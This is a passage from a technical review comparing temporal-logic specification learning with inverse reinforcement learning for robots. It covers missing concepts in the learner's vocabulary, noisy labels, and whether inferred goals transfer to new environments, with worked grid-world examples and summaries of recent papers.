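| Never recharge after touching water | 0.6 ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.99) = 2.09 | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.99) = 3.19 |
| What the learner returns | No extra rule | The wrong rule |

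An operator teaching the same rule can get different results depending on how often they go through water. If they go through it twice, the learner gains no new information, and the robot may recharge while wet. If they go through it only once, the robot learns never to recharge after touching water, even if it is standing next to a brown tile.

More demonstrations don't correct the error. If the wrong rule holds in 80% of them, the evidence favours it over no extra rule by 2.6 to 1 after five demonstrations and by more than 13,000 to 1 after fifty. If the vocabulary included brown, all five demonstrations would satisfy the drying rule. The wrong rule implies the drying rule, so the chance rate for the drying rule and the known requirement together must lie between 0.01 and 0.05. At a rate of 0.02, for example, the combination would score 3.91, higher than either alternative.

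Neither output shows that a concept is missing. When the learner returns no extra rule, every demonstration satisfies the result, so the fit looks perfect. When it returns the wrong rule, one demonstration violates it, but the scoring allows occasional failures, so the learner treats the most informative demonstration as the demonstrator's mistake.

A reward learner without brown makes a different error. Suppose a maximum-entropy IRL learner compares only routes that satisfy the known requirement, and its one feature is 1 if the robot recharges after touching water and 0 otherwise. By chance, one in five of these routes (0.01 divided by 0.05) stays out of the water before recharging. If the demonstrator stays out three times in five, the fitted penalty for recharging after touching water is ln 6, or about 1.8. If the demonstrator stays out four times in five, it is ln 16, or about 2.8. The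 penalty changes gradually, whereas the formula learner switches from one answer to another. But the penalty is the same whether or not the robot has dried off, and anyone who inspects it will see what looks like a mild preference for staying out of the water.

### Do rewards need a vocabulary too?

Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their own method relies on having propositions that encode the morally relevant signals, and that this assumption may not hold in reality. They respond that IRL algorithms also tend to rely on features to compute the reward.

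The reply is largely right when a designer picks the features by hand. In the consent experiment, IRL failed because its features described states but not actions. In the example above, both learners failed because neither could detect brown tiles. An experiment can therefore favour either method just by giving it a better vocabulary.

A designer who cannot think of the right concepts has an easier fallback with a reward learner, which can use one feature for each state instead of hand-picked features. On the 8-by-8 grid this gives 64 weights, which gradient ascent can easily handle, although a task that depends on history also needs memory. The designer can also give a formula learner one proposition for each tile, but the formulas become much longer. The drying rule has size 10 and mentions a colour four times. If each colour covers three tiles, replacing each mention with a list of three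 tiles joined by "or" raises the size to 26. The enumeration methods described earlier could not go much beyond size 8.

The two approaches differ more when the learner starts from raw input. In deep IRL, a neural network computes the reward from sensor data, and gradient descent trains the whole network on the demonstrations. If the camera records colour and the demonstrator behaves differently around brown tiles, the network can learn to respond to them without anyone naming them. A formula learner can't do this directly, because it needs to know which propositions are true before it can test a formula. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that similar networks might help to identify propositions, especially when combined with natural-language instructions, but warn that this may make the system harder to interpret.

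Learning the vocabulary can therefore make both approaches harder to interpret. Deep IRL no longer has a short list of weights to inspect. A formula with learned propositions keeps its readable structure, but the propositions may no longer have clear meanings. "G ¬p₇" clearly means "p₇ never happens", but if p₇ is the output of a network, someone still has to work out what it responds to.

Designers who use raw input must still choose, for example, which sensors to install. A network with a greyscale camera may be unable to tell brown tiles from blue ones. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that the problem is not limited to hand-made features, because any model can fail to capture the reason for some human action.

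### Learned thresholds and learned labels

Learning thresholds makes the vocabulary slightly more flexible. A learner that uses signal temporal logic can fit the threshold in each basic statement along with the rest of the formula. If a demonstrator turns on the air conditioning at 27 degrees and above but never at 25 or below, the learner can put the threshold for "hot" between those temperatures.

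Someone still has to decide which quantities to measure. If the state of the recharge grid contains only the robot's coordinates, thresholds can mark out a box around a brown tile, such as 3 ≤ x < 4 and 5 ≤ y < 6. The learner then has a word for that place but not for the colour, and on another grid the same box might contain lava.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab and colleagues, April 2026) treats the label of each state as an unknown in the same satisfiability problem as the machine's transitions. Their earlier method took the labels as input. In the new method, a variable L(p, k) is true if state k has label p, and each state must have exactly one label. The evidence again consists of negative examples, which are pairs of histories that must lead to different nodes, but each pair now constrains the transitions and the labels together.

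One test used a 4-by-4 warehouse in which a robot repeatedly carried items from one corner to the opposite one and avoided four dangerous cells. The program had the sequences of cells and the robot's action probabilities, but not the purpose of any cell. From histories of up to nine steps, it found 12 solutions, which differed only in the names of labels and nodes. All 12 gave distinct labels to the pickup cell, the drop-off cell and the dangerous cells, and gave the remaining cells a single label.

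In a task where the robot patrols four rooms, the exhaustive version of the method produced over 414 million informative pairs from histories of up to nine steps, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed a version that looks for pairs of histories that lead to the same node in about half of the remaining candidate machines and to different nodes in the other half. If the demonstrator then acts differently after the two histories, the program can eliminate about half of the candidates. This version needed about 292,000 pairs and half the computing time.

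The designer still supplies a finite list of states and an upper limit on the number of nodes, and the program must be able to look up how the demonstrator would act after any history. It could then, in principle, find the brown tiles on the recharge grid by identifying the cells that a wet robot crosses before heading for the charger. But it would return them as an unnamed list of cells, and a person would have to notice that they were all brown. The labels also apply only to that grid's cells, so they do not show which cells of a new grid should count as brown.

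### Propositions with names and examples

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the names of the propositions and learns how to recognise them. It trains a neural network to predict whether each proposition is true from images or other sensor data, using a small set of trajectories with true-or-false labels for every proposition at every step. A person can then write any task as a reward machine over the propositions, and the agent generates its own rewards by feeding the network's labels into the machine. The method learns the labelling function, but a specification learner would still have to infer the goal from demonstrations.

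One of the tests used a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. Each training trajectory involved at most one box, but the agent outperformed every one of those trajectories on a task that required it to pick up the three boxes one after another. In an image-based grid of coloured shapes, the agent always visited a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order, which the random movements in the training data did only 4% of the time.

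The paper also offers some evidence on the parity claim. Li and colleagues trained another network to predict the rewards for the test tasks without learning separate propositions. In the robot domain, with limited training data, an agent that used this network earned high predicted rewards but almost no true reward. Like deep IRL, the network had to get from raw input to a reward without named concepts in between, but it was not an IRL learner, since its training data included rewards for the tasks.

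Propositions alone were not enough, however. With only the reward machine's rewards, the agent scored zero on all the robot tasks too. It also needed estimates of how close it was to making each proposition true or false, which it learned from the same labelled data. The program combined these estimates using the same rules for "and" and "or" as robustness scores.

People still choose the propositions and provide the labelled examples. In these experiments, a hand-written function produced the labels, although Li and colleagues say human annotators could supply them instead. If nobody lists "brown", the network is not trained to recognise it. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a proposition can be ambiguous even when the formal language around it is precise.

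### Language models as a source of structure

People who demonstrate a task can often also explain it. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, built a tool called Janaka that uses both the demonstrations and the explanation. A language model proposes five formulas based on the demonstration traces and an explanation in English. If none fits the traces well enough, Janaka replaces parts of the best ones with blanks, and a constraint solver fills them in to improve the fit.

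In one example, the explanation was that a user who logs in stays logged in until they log out or the session expires. The language model began its formula with "eventually" instead of "always", which made the requirement far too weak, and Janaka corrected this. In 16 of 17 case studies, Gupta and colleagues judged the final formula good enough to express the intended meaning. The language model produced nothing useful when given traces without an explanation, and the solver found nothing useful within its time limit when it started from an empty template.

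A better fit to the traces did not always mean a better formula. For a home security system, the solver raised the fit from 1.72 to 4.97, but the researchers' grade for how well the formula captured the intended meaning fell from 3.75 to 2.50 out of 5.

Janaka doesn't invent propositions. Gupta and colleagues assume that the explanation and the traces already contain the important ones, and their explanations include a key such as "p = user logs in". Even a much better language model than the ChatGPT 4.0 they used would not remove this assumption. An explanation could still reveal a missing word, though. If an operator explained, "I crossed the brown tile to dry off", and the vocabulary lacked that concept, a program could prompt the operator for a way to detect it.

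*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) gives the language model more freedom. The robot sees one to three demonstrations and reconstructs the scene as a set of objects with positions, shapes and relations. A vision-language model then proposes short Python programs that could describe the demonstrator's intent. Each program turns a scene into a specification in a small part of linear temporal logic (LTL), with goals, ordered subgoals and constraints. A planner scores each program by how reasonable the demonstrations would have been if the demonstrator had been following its specification, and the model uses the scores to propose better programs.

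These programs can define concepts that nobody listed in advance. If a demonstrator puts utensils upright in a pot in order of size, a program can pick out the utensils, sort them by size and create a subgoal for each. It can also query the vision-language model, for example to find out which objects are fluffy. On new scenes, after one demonstration, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of vision-language planners without this kind of inference. After three demonstrations, it was 28 points higher.

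Much of the vocabulary remains fixed even here. The basic relations are "in", "on" and "holding", along with adjustable constraints on how objects sit or how the robot grips them. The researchers also supply the perception system and the planner, whose three operations are picking, moving and placing. No program can use a property that neither the reconstruction nor the images capture, such as the weight of a box. With so few demonstrations, several concepts may also fit equally well. If the utensils lay in order of size from left to right, the planner's score might not reveal whether the demonstrator was ordering them by size or by position.

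### When the labels are wrong

Even with a complete vocabulary, sensors sometimes give wrong readings. Earlier work on noisy data mostly assumed that a few traces had the wrong label, such as a good trace labeled "bad". *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, July 2026) instead allows for errors inside the traces.

Their method assumes that each recorded trace differs from the true one in at most k true-or-false values, so it replaces each recorded trace with the group of all traces within that distance. For example, with k = 1 and the propositions a and b, a recording of a followed by b could stand for itself or any of the four traces that differ from it in one value. The learner searches for a short formula such that each group of good traces contains at least one trace that satisfies it, and each group of bad traces contains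 at least one that violates it. The formula may fail this condition for a limited share of groups.

The groups grow quickly as k increases. A ten-step trace with four propositions contains 40 values, so its group has 41 members when k = 1 and 102,091 when k = 4.

Fahim and colleagues tested their method by generating good and bad traces from a known formula and then corrupting some of the values. They compared it with Flie, a learner that tolerates misclassified traces but treats the values in them as correct. The new method also lets users require certain propositions to appear in the learned formula. Flie lacked this option, so the researchers added it to a modified version, which is the fairer comparison.

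In one test, on an air-conditioning system, the true rule was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), meaning that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four versions of the test, the new method returned G(AC → occupied), meaning that the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied. This reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature and the delay. A controller that never turned on the air conditioning would satisfy the returned formula. Modified Flie found the same formula in one of the four versions.

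The new method recovered part of the structure of five out of six other formulas. For example, when the true rule was G(x₁ → G x₀), it found G(x₁ → x₀), while modified Flie found x₁ → G x₀, which applies only if x₁ is true at the start. But the new method did not recover the exact formula in any of the ten tests. It also took up to 73 seconds, compared with at most 6 for modified Flie. The researchers judged by inspection which formulas were closer to the true ones, and describe the results as preliminary.

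The user has to choose the propositions, the value of k and any propositions that must appear. Even a proposition like "hot" depends on a threshold that someone set beforehand.

Allowing for wrong labels can also hide a missing word. In the recharge example without brown, some demonstrations break the incorrect rule "never recharge after touching water" because a blue label comes before a yellow one. If the robot touched only one water tile in each of these demonstrations, a learner with k = 1 could treat the blue label as a sensor error, and all five demonstrations would then be consistent with the rule.

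### Detecting that no hypothesis fits

Rather than add more words, Bobu and colleagues try to detect when the existing ones are inadequate. Their method learns a cost function, which works like a reward with the sign reversed, and models the probability of a trajectory ξ as proportional to

exp(−β θ · Φ(ξ))

where Φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, θ gives their relative weights and β measures how closely the person follows them. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and a large β means that the person nearly always chooses the best option. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ, and keep the length of θ at 1 so that different values of β are comparable. If β is low for every possible θ, no combination of the known features explains the person's behaviour. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

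In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature missing from the model, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis.

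The test became less reliable when the participants started in a different position, even though the arm's route started and ended in the same places as before. Some of the participants who kept the cup away from their bodies now also kept it away from the laptop, and from one such demonstration the robot confidently inferred that the laptop mattered. Others passed close to the laptop, which produced low confidence. Varied demonstrations can therefore show that a feature is missing when a single one does not. With all 12 together, confidence was low, though slightly higher for the laptop than for the alternatives.

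Confidence can also be low when the robot already has the relevant feature. When participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the best path by the robot's definition of the feature went straight down and then along the tabletop. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the goal clearly.

In a second study, also with 12 people, participants pushed the robot to correct it while it was moving. The robot compared each push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If a much gentler push would have been enough, the person was probably trying to change something else, so the robot learned less from that correction. When the relevant feature was missing, this method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every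 push, although it did not learn what the missing feature was. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes, but they did not rate the robot as better at understanding or completing the task.

Bobu and colleagues include temporal logic specifications among the goal models that can be incomplete, but their experiments cover only weighted features. The closest counterpart to β in specification inference is λ, the weight on satisfying the formula, and it would not have revealed the missing colour in the recharge example. When the learner returns no extra rule, all five demonstrations satisfy the known requirement, so the best-fitting λ has no upper limit and the learner would have the highest possible confidence in an incomplete specification.

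The detour to the brown tile is the clue that λ does not capture. A reward learner that penalizes each step would treat the detour as inefficient and lower its estimate of β. The yes-or-no goal does not penalize a longer route. If the wind makes longer routes riskier, a causal-entropy planner can still assign the detour a low probability, as in the search that DISS performs. But the search would then try to explain the detour in terms of red, blue and yellow. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive set of hypotheses makes this kind of error harder to detect, because some hypothesis will fit each demonstration reasonably well. It may take many more demonstrations before no single hypothesis fits them all.

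## Does the inferred goal survive a change of environment?

Even with a complete vocabulary, a learner can infer a goal that works only where the demonstrations took place. This matters because people usually infer a goal, instead of copying actions, so that the robot can work out what to do somewhere new. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that formulas transfer to new environments better than rewards do, and they support this with a small change to their lava grid.

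### One charging tile fewer

With the water and drying tiles removed, the agent only had to recharge while avoiding lava. Maximum-entropy IRL inferred a reward based on three features: red, yellow and "is wet". An agent that maximised this reward with a discount factor of 0.69 avoided the lava and recharged. After the charging tile at the top left was removed, an agent with the same reward and discount factor crossed lava to reach another charger, although there was a safe route.

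Made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the learned reward is 10 for yellow and −3 for red, and the episode ends when the robot recharges. The robot can choose among three routes:

| Route | Value with γ = 0.69 | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four safe steps to the near charger | 2.27 | 6.56 | 10 |
| Five steps to the far charger, with lava on the third | 0.58 | 3.72 | 7 |
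| Nine safe steps to the far charger | 0.35 | 3.87 | 10 |

With γ = 0.69, the robot goes to the near charger if there is one. Otherwise it goes through the lava, because that route is worth 10 × 0.69⁵ − 3 × 0.69³, or about 0.58, while the route that avoids the lava is worth 10 × 0.69⁹, or about 0.35. The four extra steps needed to avoid the lava reduce the discounted value of recharging by more than the discounted lava penalty.

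In the first grid, the near charger would be the best choice even with no lava penalty, so good behaviour there is no evidence that the penalty is large enough. In the second grid, the penalty has to exceed about 3.7. A penalty above 6.9 would keep the robot out of the lava on any map without wind, because the robot can recharge one step after touching lava at the earliest, and that future reward is worth at most 10 × 0.69 when it touches the lava. An engineer who knew the planner's discount factor could therefore set a safe minimum penalty, but IRL does not do this by itself.

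The evidence comes from one grid and one low discount factor, 0.69, at which a reward ten steps ahead keeps only 2.4% of its value. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would avoid the lava with other discount factors, but they object that having to search for them defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. In the table, 0.9 is high enough to avoid the lava. The original maximum-entropy IRL adds up the rewards along a path without discounting, and a planner that did the same would choose a safe route for any positive penalty. If the learned reward came from that model, part of the failure was due to planning with a discount that the model did not include.

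### How a reward absorbs its training environment

A more general problem is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a family of changes to a reward that leave the optimal policy as it was, and Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to explain why learned rewards can fail in new environments. Each change has the form

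r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. This is known as reward shaping. The extra terms cancel along a route, because the robot gains γΦ(s₁) when it enters state s₁ and loses the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves. If Φ is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and that is the same for every route from the starting state s₀.

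Shaping does no harm if the reward function takes the actual next state as an input, since the terms then cancel on any map. The trouble starts when the learned reward depends only on the state and the action. A learner can still fit a shaped reward by replacing s′ with T(s, a), the state that action a led to during training:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

The reward now contains information about the training map. Suppose a robot at a junction can reach a charger worth 10 in two steps by going east or in six by going west. With γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 8.1 and 5.31. If Φ is the value of the best route from each state, the shaped reward for an action is its advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best available action. Each step of the eastern route then earns 0 and the western route earns −2.79 in total, so the robot correctly goes east.

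Suppose someone builds a wall just east of the junction. The learned reward for "go east at the junction" is still 0, so the robot maximizes its learned reward by pushing against the wall forever. Under the true reward, it would turn round and collect 5.31 by the western route.

The two rewards are like policy-equivalent reward machines, which produce the same behaviour in one environment but can produce different behaviour in another. The lava reward could not have gone wrong in this way, because its features described the robot's tile and whether the robot was wet, not its actions; its weakness was the size of the penalty.

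### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to separate the reward from the shaping. The program alternates between two tasks. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of its own policy, and it adjusts the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

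D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)]

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward, which the program keeps for use in new environments, and h accounts for the shaping. Without this split, the best possible f is the demonstrator's advantage, which has the same problem as the reward at the junction.

Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's policy transfers to any dynamics under two conditions. First, the true reward must also depend only on the state. Second, all states in the training environment must be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the robot can reach both from the same state in a single step.

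An ordinary grid can fail the second condition. If the robot has to move at every step, it alternates between black and white tiles, as on a chessboard, and no link connects the two colors. With γ = 0.9, a learner could subtract 1 from the reward of every black tile and add 0.9 to the reward of every white tile without changing the optimal policy. In a new environment where the robot can stand still, it might stay on a white tile and collect the extra 0.9 at every step. Letting the robot stand still during training would link the two colors and prevent this.

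Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. The constant makes no difference if all episodes have the same length. But if episodes end when the robot recharges, a positive constant encourages it to delay recharging, and a negative constant encourages it to recharge sooner.

In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a goal by going left around a wall, and the researchers then moved the wall so that the agent had to go right. The agent then reached the goal consistently only with a state-only reward learned by AIRL. The state-action rewards encouraged it to follow its old path, which was now blocked.

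In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With AIRL's state-only reward, the altered robot still learned to move forwards, by turning to face that way and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, less than half the 315.5 scored by a robot trained on the true reward, but well above the −58.8 scored by a policy copied directly from the original robot.

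A state-only reward can also reduce performance in the original environment. On a standard running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. Some goals, such as the consent norm, cannot be expressed as a state-only reward, so using this restriction to help the reward transfer would prevent IRL from learning them.

### Demonstrations from several environments

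Watching the demonstrator in more than one environment also reduces the ambiguity. A shaped reward that fits the first environment usually makes wrong predictions in the second, so the learner can discard it. In the lava example, if a demonstrator who discounts at 0.69 still takes the nine-step route in the second grid, the penalty must be greater than 3.7.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough to learn a reward that works in others. In its example, two grids have the same features but different layouts. Teaching in the first grid produces a reward that works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves a larger set of possible rewards, some of which fail in the first.

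Two environments can be enough to learn a reward that transfers, if they differ sufficiently. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) measure this difference as an angle between the sets of reward changes that go undetected in each environment. The larger the angle, the better the learned reward transfers. Similarly, when a surveyor locates a point by crossing two lines, a small error in either line moves the crossing a long way if the lines are nearly parallel.

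Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to request the next demonstration. For each available environment, the program estimates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour there would respond to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After an initial phase in which it tries every environment in turn, it picks the most informative one. The researchers prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the learned policy's shortfall in a new environment is at most

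(a constant) / (number of demonstrations) + (a bias from what the training environments never revealed)

More demonstrations reduce only the first term, and the second shrinks only if the designer adds environments of a different kind. The proof assumes finitely many states, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a demonstrator with a known level of randomness.

The experiments tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst shortfall over 1,000 environments that the learner had not seen. One set of ten training environments was uniformly diverse, and the other mixed similar environments with very different ones.

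| Method | Shortfall × 100, uniformly diverse set | Shortfall × 100, mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses the environment from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, learner chooses after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, all ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, inferring a reward transferred worse than copying the demonstrator's actions, which undercuts the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning. With a uniformly diverse set, using all ten environments removed most of the shortfall. How the learner chose among environments made little difference in that set, but it mattered more in the mixed set.

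In a test with 100 mazes, the learner often chose mazes for demonstration where the demonstrator could not reach any goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the remaining cells. When the learner chose the mazes itself from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what a fixed rotation achieved with 100.

A learner also needs information about the states that matter in the new environment, which a single demonstrator may never visit. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool data from agents that pursue different goals in the same environment. They assume the agents' rewards are combinations of a few shared components, so each agent can leave some states unvisited as long as others visit them.

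None of this helps with the tasks mentioned earlier for which no single Markovian reward works in both of two environments.

### Planning again from a formula

A formula has no weights to rebalance when the map changes, so the automaton for "reach yellow and avoid red" stays the same. A planner combines it with the new map to form a new product MDP, then looks for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. In the altered lava grid, only the safe route satisfies the formula, even if it is much longer. Shaping cannot affect the formula because it refers only to colours, not actions.

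This protection depends partly on how the planner treats time. Suppose a five-step route runs beside the lava, and wind blows the robot in on one trip out of five, while a nine-step route is completely safe. A planner that maximises the probability of success chooses the safe route. A planner that gives a reward of 1 for success and discounts it by a factor of 0.69 per step values the risky route at 0.125 and the safe one at 0.035, so it trades safety for speed even when the goal is a formula.

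Some methods also plan for changes that happen while the robot is working. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, use the example of an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, without touching coral. The fish can swim away. The program uses demonstrations to learn an automaton whose probabilities reflect how the demonstrator preferred to do the task. It then treats the rest of the world as an opponent in a game and looks for a strategy that completes the task whatever the fish do.

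Watanabe and colleagues have a designer supply the safety rule rather than relying on demonstrations for it. The program enforces this rule throughout learning, so the automaton never accepts an unsafe trace. This covers dangers the demonstrator never encountered, provided the designer has thought of them.

### The coffee task on two maps

Although a formula does not change between environments, which formula is inferred depends on where the demonstrations took place. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a mug, take it to the coffee machine and then go to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles.

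Their program assumes that the demonstrator satisfies some formula almost as efficiently as possible, by a measure such as path length. It proposes a short formula that fits the demonstrations, then plans the most efficient trajectory that satisfies it. If that trajectory is substantially more efficient than the demonstration, the demonstrator must have had a reason not to take it, so the formula is missing a rule. The program adds the trajectory to a list of behaviours that the true formula must forbid, then searches for another formula. If no formula of the current size works, it allows a larger one.

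From a demonstration on one map, the program learned to avoid the obstacles, to reach the coffee machine and the goal, and to fetch the mug before the coffee. It did not learn to reach the coffee machine before the goal. On that map, the best trajectory that followed this rule was as good as the best trajectory without it, so the program could not infer the rule from the demonstration. On another map, a robot using the learned formula could go to the goal before the coffee machine.

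Chou and colleagues then added a demonstration from a second map, where the demonstrator passed up a more efficient route to the goal and doubled back for the coffee. The program first proposed visiting the mug, the coffee machine and the goal in any order. It found a more efficient trajectory that satisfied this proposal, so it next proposed the complete formula. The researchers used that formula to plan on a third map. As with rewards, a second environment supplied information missing from the first.

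The method also does not treat every regularity in the demonstrations as a rule. In another experiment, the researchers recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality to teach a seven-jointed robot arm to press a faucet button, grasp a cup and deliver it to a customer without tilting it. Both demonstrations passed through a region that had nothing to do with the task. The program left that region out of its formula because passing through it did not add to the cost, so no rule was necessary to explain it. The program recovered the true formula on its third attempt, and each attempt took about 30 minutes.

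This test depends on a good model of the demonstrator's costs. If a person takes a longer route out of habit, or to avoid a noisy machine that the cost function leaves out, the program may infer a false rule to explain the extra distance.

### Where a formula fails in a new scene

The KL score, by contrast, does not increase when the learner adds a rule that the environment already enforces. Suppose the only charger in the training grid is in a dead end behind a brown tile, so the robot cannot recharge without crossing brown. Every demonstration then satisfies "never recharge before crossing brown", and so does every random trace that reaches the charger. Adding this rule to the known task therefore changes neither the chance satisfaction rate nor the score.

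A tie can still cause problems. The search by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues starts from the strictest formulas, so it would return the version with the unnecessary rule if that rule were among the candidates. On a new grid, the robot would make pointless detours to brown tiles, and if the grid had no brown tiles, it could not satisfy the formula.

Inference can also produce an overly strict formula when the demonstrations don't cover some situations. If no demonstrator enters the water, every demonstration satisfies both "never touch water" and the true drying rule, and the KL score favours "never touch water" because it is stricter. The error has no effect until the robot reaches a grid where the only way to a charger is through water.

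When no route satisfies the formula, every policy has zero probability of success. If lava surrounds all the chargers, standing still scores no higher than walking into the lava under the formula, while a reward function still ranks the two. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that an agent following their formula must perform the whole task even after such changes to the grid, but this holds only if the new grid allows it. However, a planner can check in advance whether the product MDP has a path to an accepting state, and alert someone if it doesn't. A planner that maximises a reward gives no such warning, because it always finds some best plan.

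With a graded measure such as violation cost, the agent could choose the least bad option. Someone would then have to decide whether a moment in lava is worse than an empty battery, which brings back the problem of setting weights.

Finally, a proposition can change meaning. In another building, brown tiles might be ordinary carpet, and a robot that crossed them would recharge while wet. It would also do so if its sensor mistook shadows for brown tiles. A reward with a feature for brown tiles has the same problem. In the coffee task, the formula could transfer because Chou and colleagues updated the labelling function by telling the program where the mug, the coffee machine and the other regions were on each map.

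### A game between a formula and a policy

Cho and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale with ILCL, their method for learning a temporal constraint when the task's reward is already known. ILCL alternates between finding a formula and retraining the policy, which they describe as a game between a constraint player and a policy player. In each round, the constraint player tries to exclude the traces of every policy found so far.

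Each proposition compares one measurement with a threshold, for example "the distance to the nearest red region is greater than 0.2". The constraint player's genetic search starts with simple formulas and some random variations, and adjusts every candidate's thresholds. After several rounds, the program returns the formula whose policy chooses actions closest to the demonstrator's.

The policy player trains on the product of the environment and the formula's automaton. The program can evaluate a formula only at the end of an episode, so it spreads the penalty for a violation evenly over all the steps. The penalty combines a fixed amount for any violation with an amount that grows with its severity, as measured by robustness. The policy then maximises the task reward minus λ times this penalty, and the program adjusts λ during training. The policy therefore learns a yes-or-no constraint through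 a weighted penalty.

The four tasks were simulated, and the new environments differed considerably from the originals:

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | A workspace 1.5 times larger, with regions of different number, size and position |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | The same |
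| Wiping | Press firmly on the surface between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
| Peg insertion | Keep the peg against the hole once it tilts past a certain angle, and against the gripper's jaw until it is fully in | 100, with holes tilted by up to 10° | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° in either direction |

Cho and colleagues compared ILCL with five other methods. Three of them, ICRL, TCL and MTICL, learn constraints that depend only on the current state and action. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL (an extension of AIRL), are hierarchical methods that can divide a task into stages. All the methods received the same features related to the true rule. The hierarchical methods had to learn the reward and received additional features related to it, while ILCL used the task's reward function directly.

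The choice of features made transfer easier. In the peg task, the robot measured positions and angles relative to the hole, so "tilted by 35 degrees" meant the same thing whichever way the hole faced. In the navigation tasks, it measured the distance to the nearest region of each colour rather than its own position on the map.

For each new environment, the researchers trained a fresh policy with the learned constraint or reward. They then measured the violation rate, the share of trajectories that break the true rule at some point. ILCL had the lowest rate on every task. The other five methods all exceeded 85.9% on every task, except for Hier-AIRL on wiping. Its rate there was lower partly because the robot often got stuck at the starting point and failed to complete the task.

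ILCL also broke the true rule often in some tests. On peg insertion in new environments, its violation rate was 63.3%, although the violations were small on average. Cho and colleagues attribute the high rate partly to how it is measured, since an episode counts as a failure even if the robot breaks the rule for a single step. They also attribute it to the weighted penalty, which softens the constraint so that the policy can break the rule sometimes to get a higher reward, and does so more often in unfamiliar settings.

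A further test supports the second explanation. The researchers took one learned formula for each task and examined 1,000 trajectories that satisfied it, so that policies failing to follow their formulas could not affect the results. In the peg task, 11.2% of these trajectories violated the true rule. The rates were 1.3% and 18.5% for the two navigation tasks and zero for wiping. The comparison with 63.3% is rough because 11.2% comes from one example formula and 63.3% is an average over several. Still, it suggests that most violations in the peg task occurred because the policy did not follow the formula rather than because the formula was wrong.

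Small errors in the learned thresholds may explain some of the remaining violations. In the peg example, the learned formula required the peg to tilt by more than 34.68°, while the true rule required more than 34.88°. A robot that stopped tilting the peg between those two angles would meet the learned threshold but not the true one.

Cho and colleagues also transferred the peg constraint from simulation to a real robot arm, which inserted a peg into holes tilted by −25°, 60° and 90°. They did not report a success rate. The robot could reuse the formula for each hole, but it had to learn a new policy, which took four hours and up to 10,000 steps of practice on the real arm.

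## Head-to-head experiments and how fair they are

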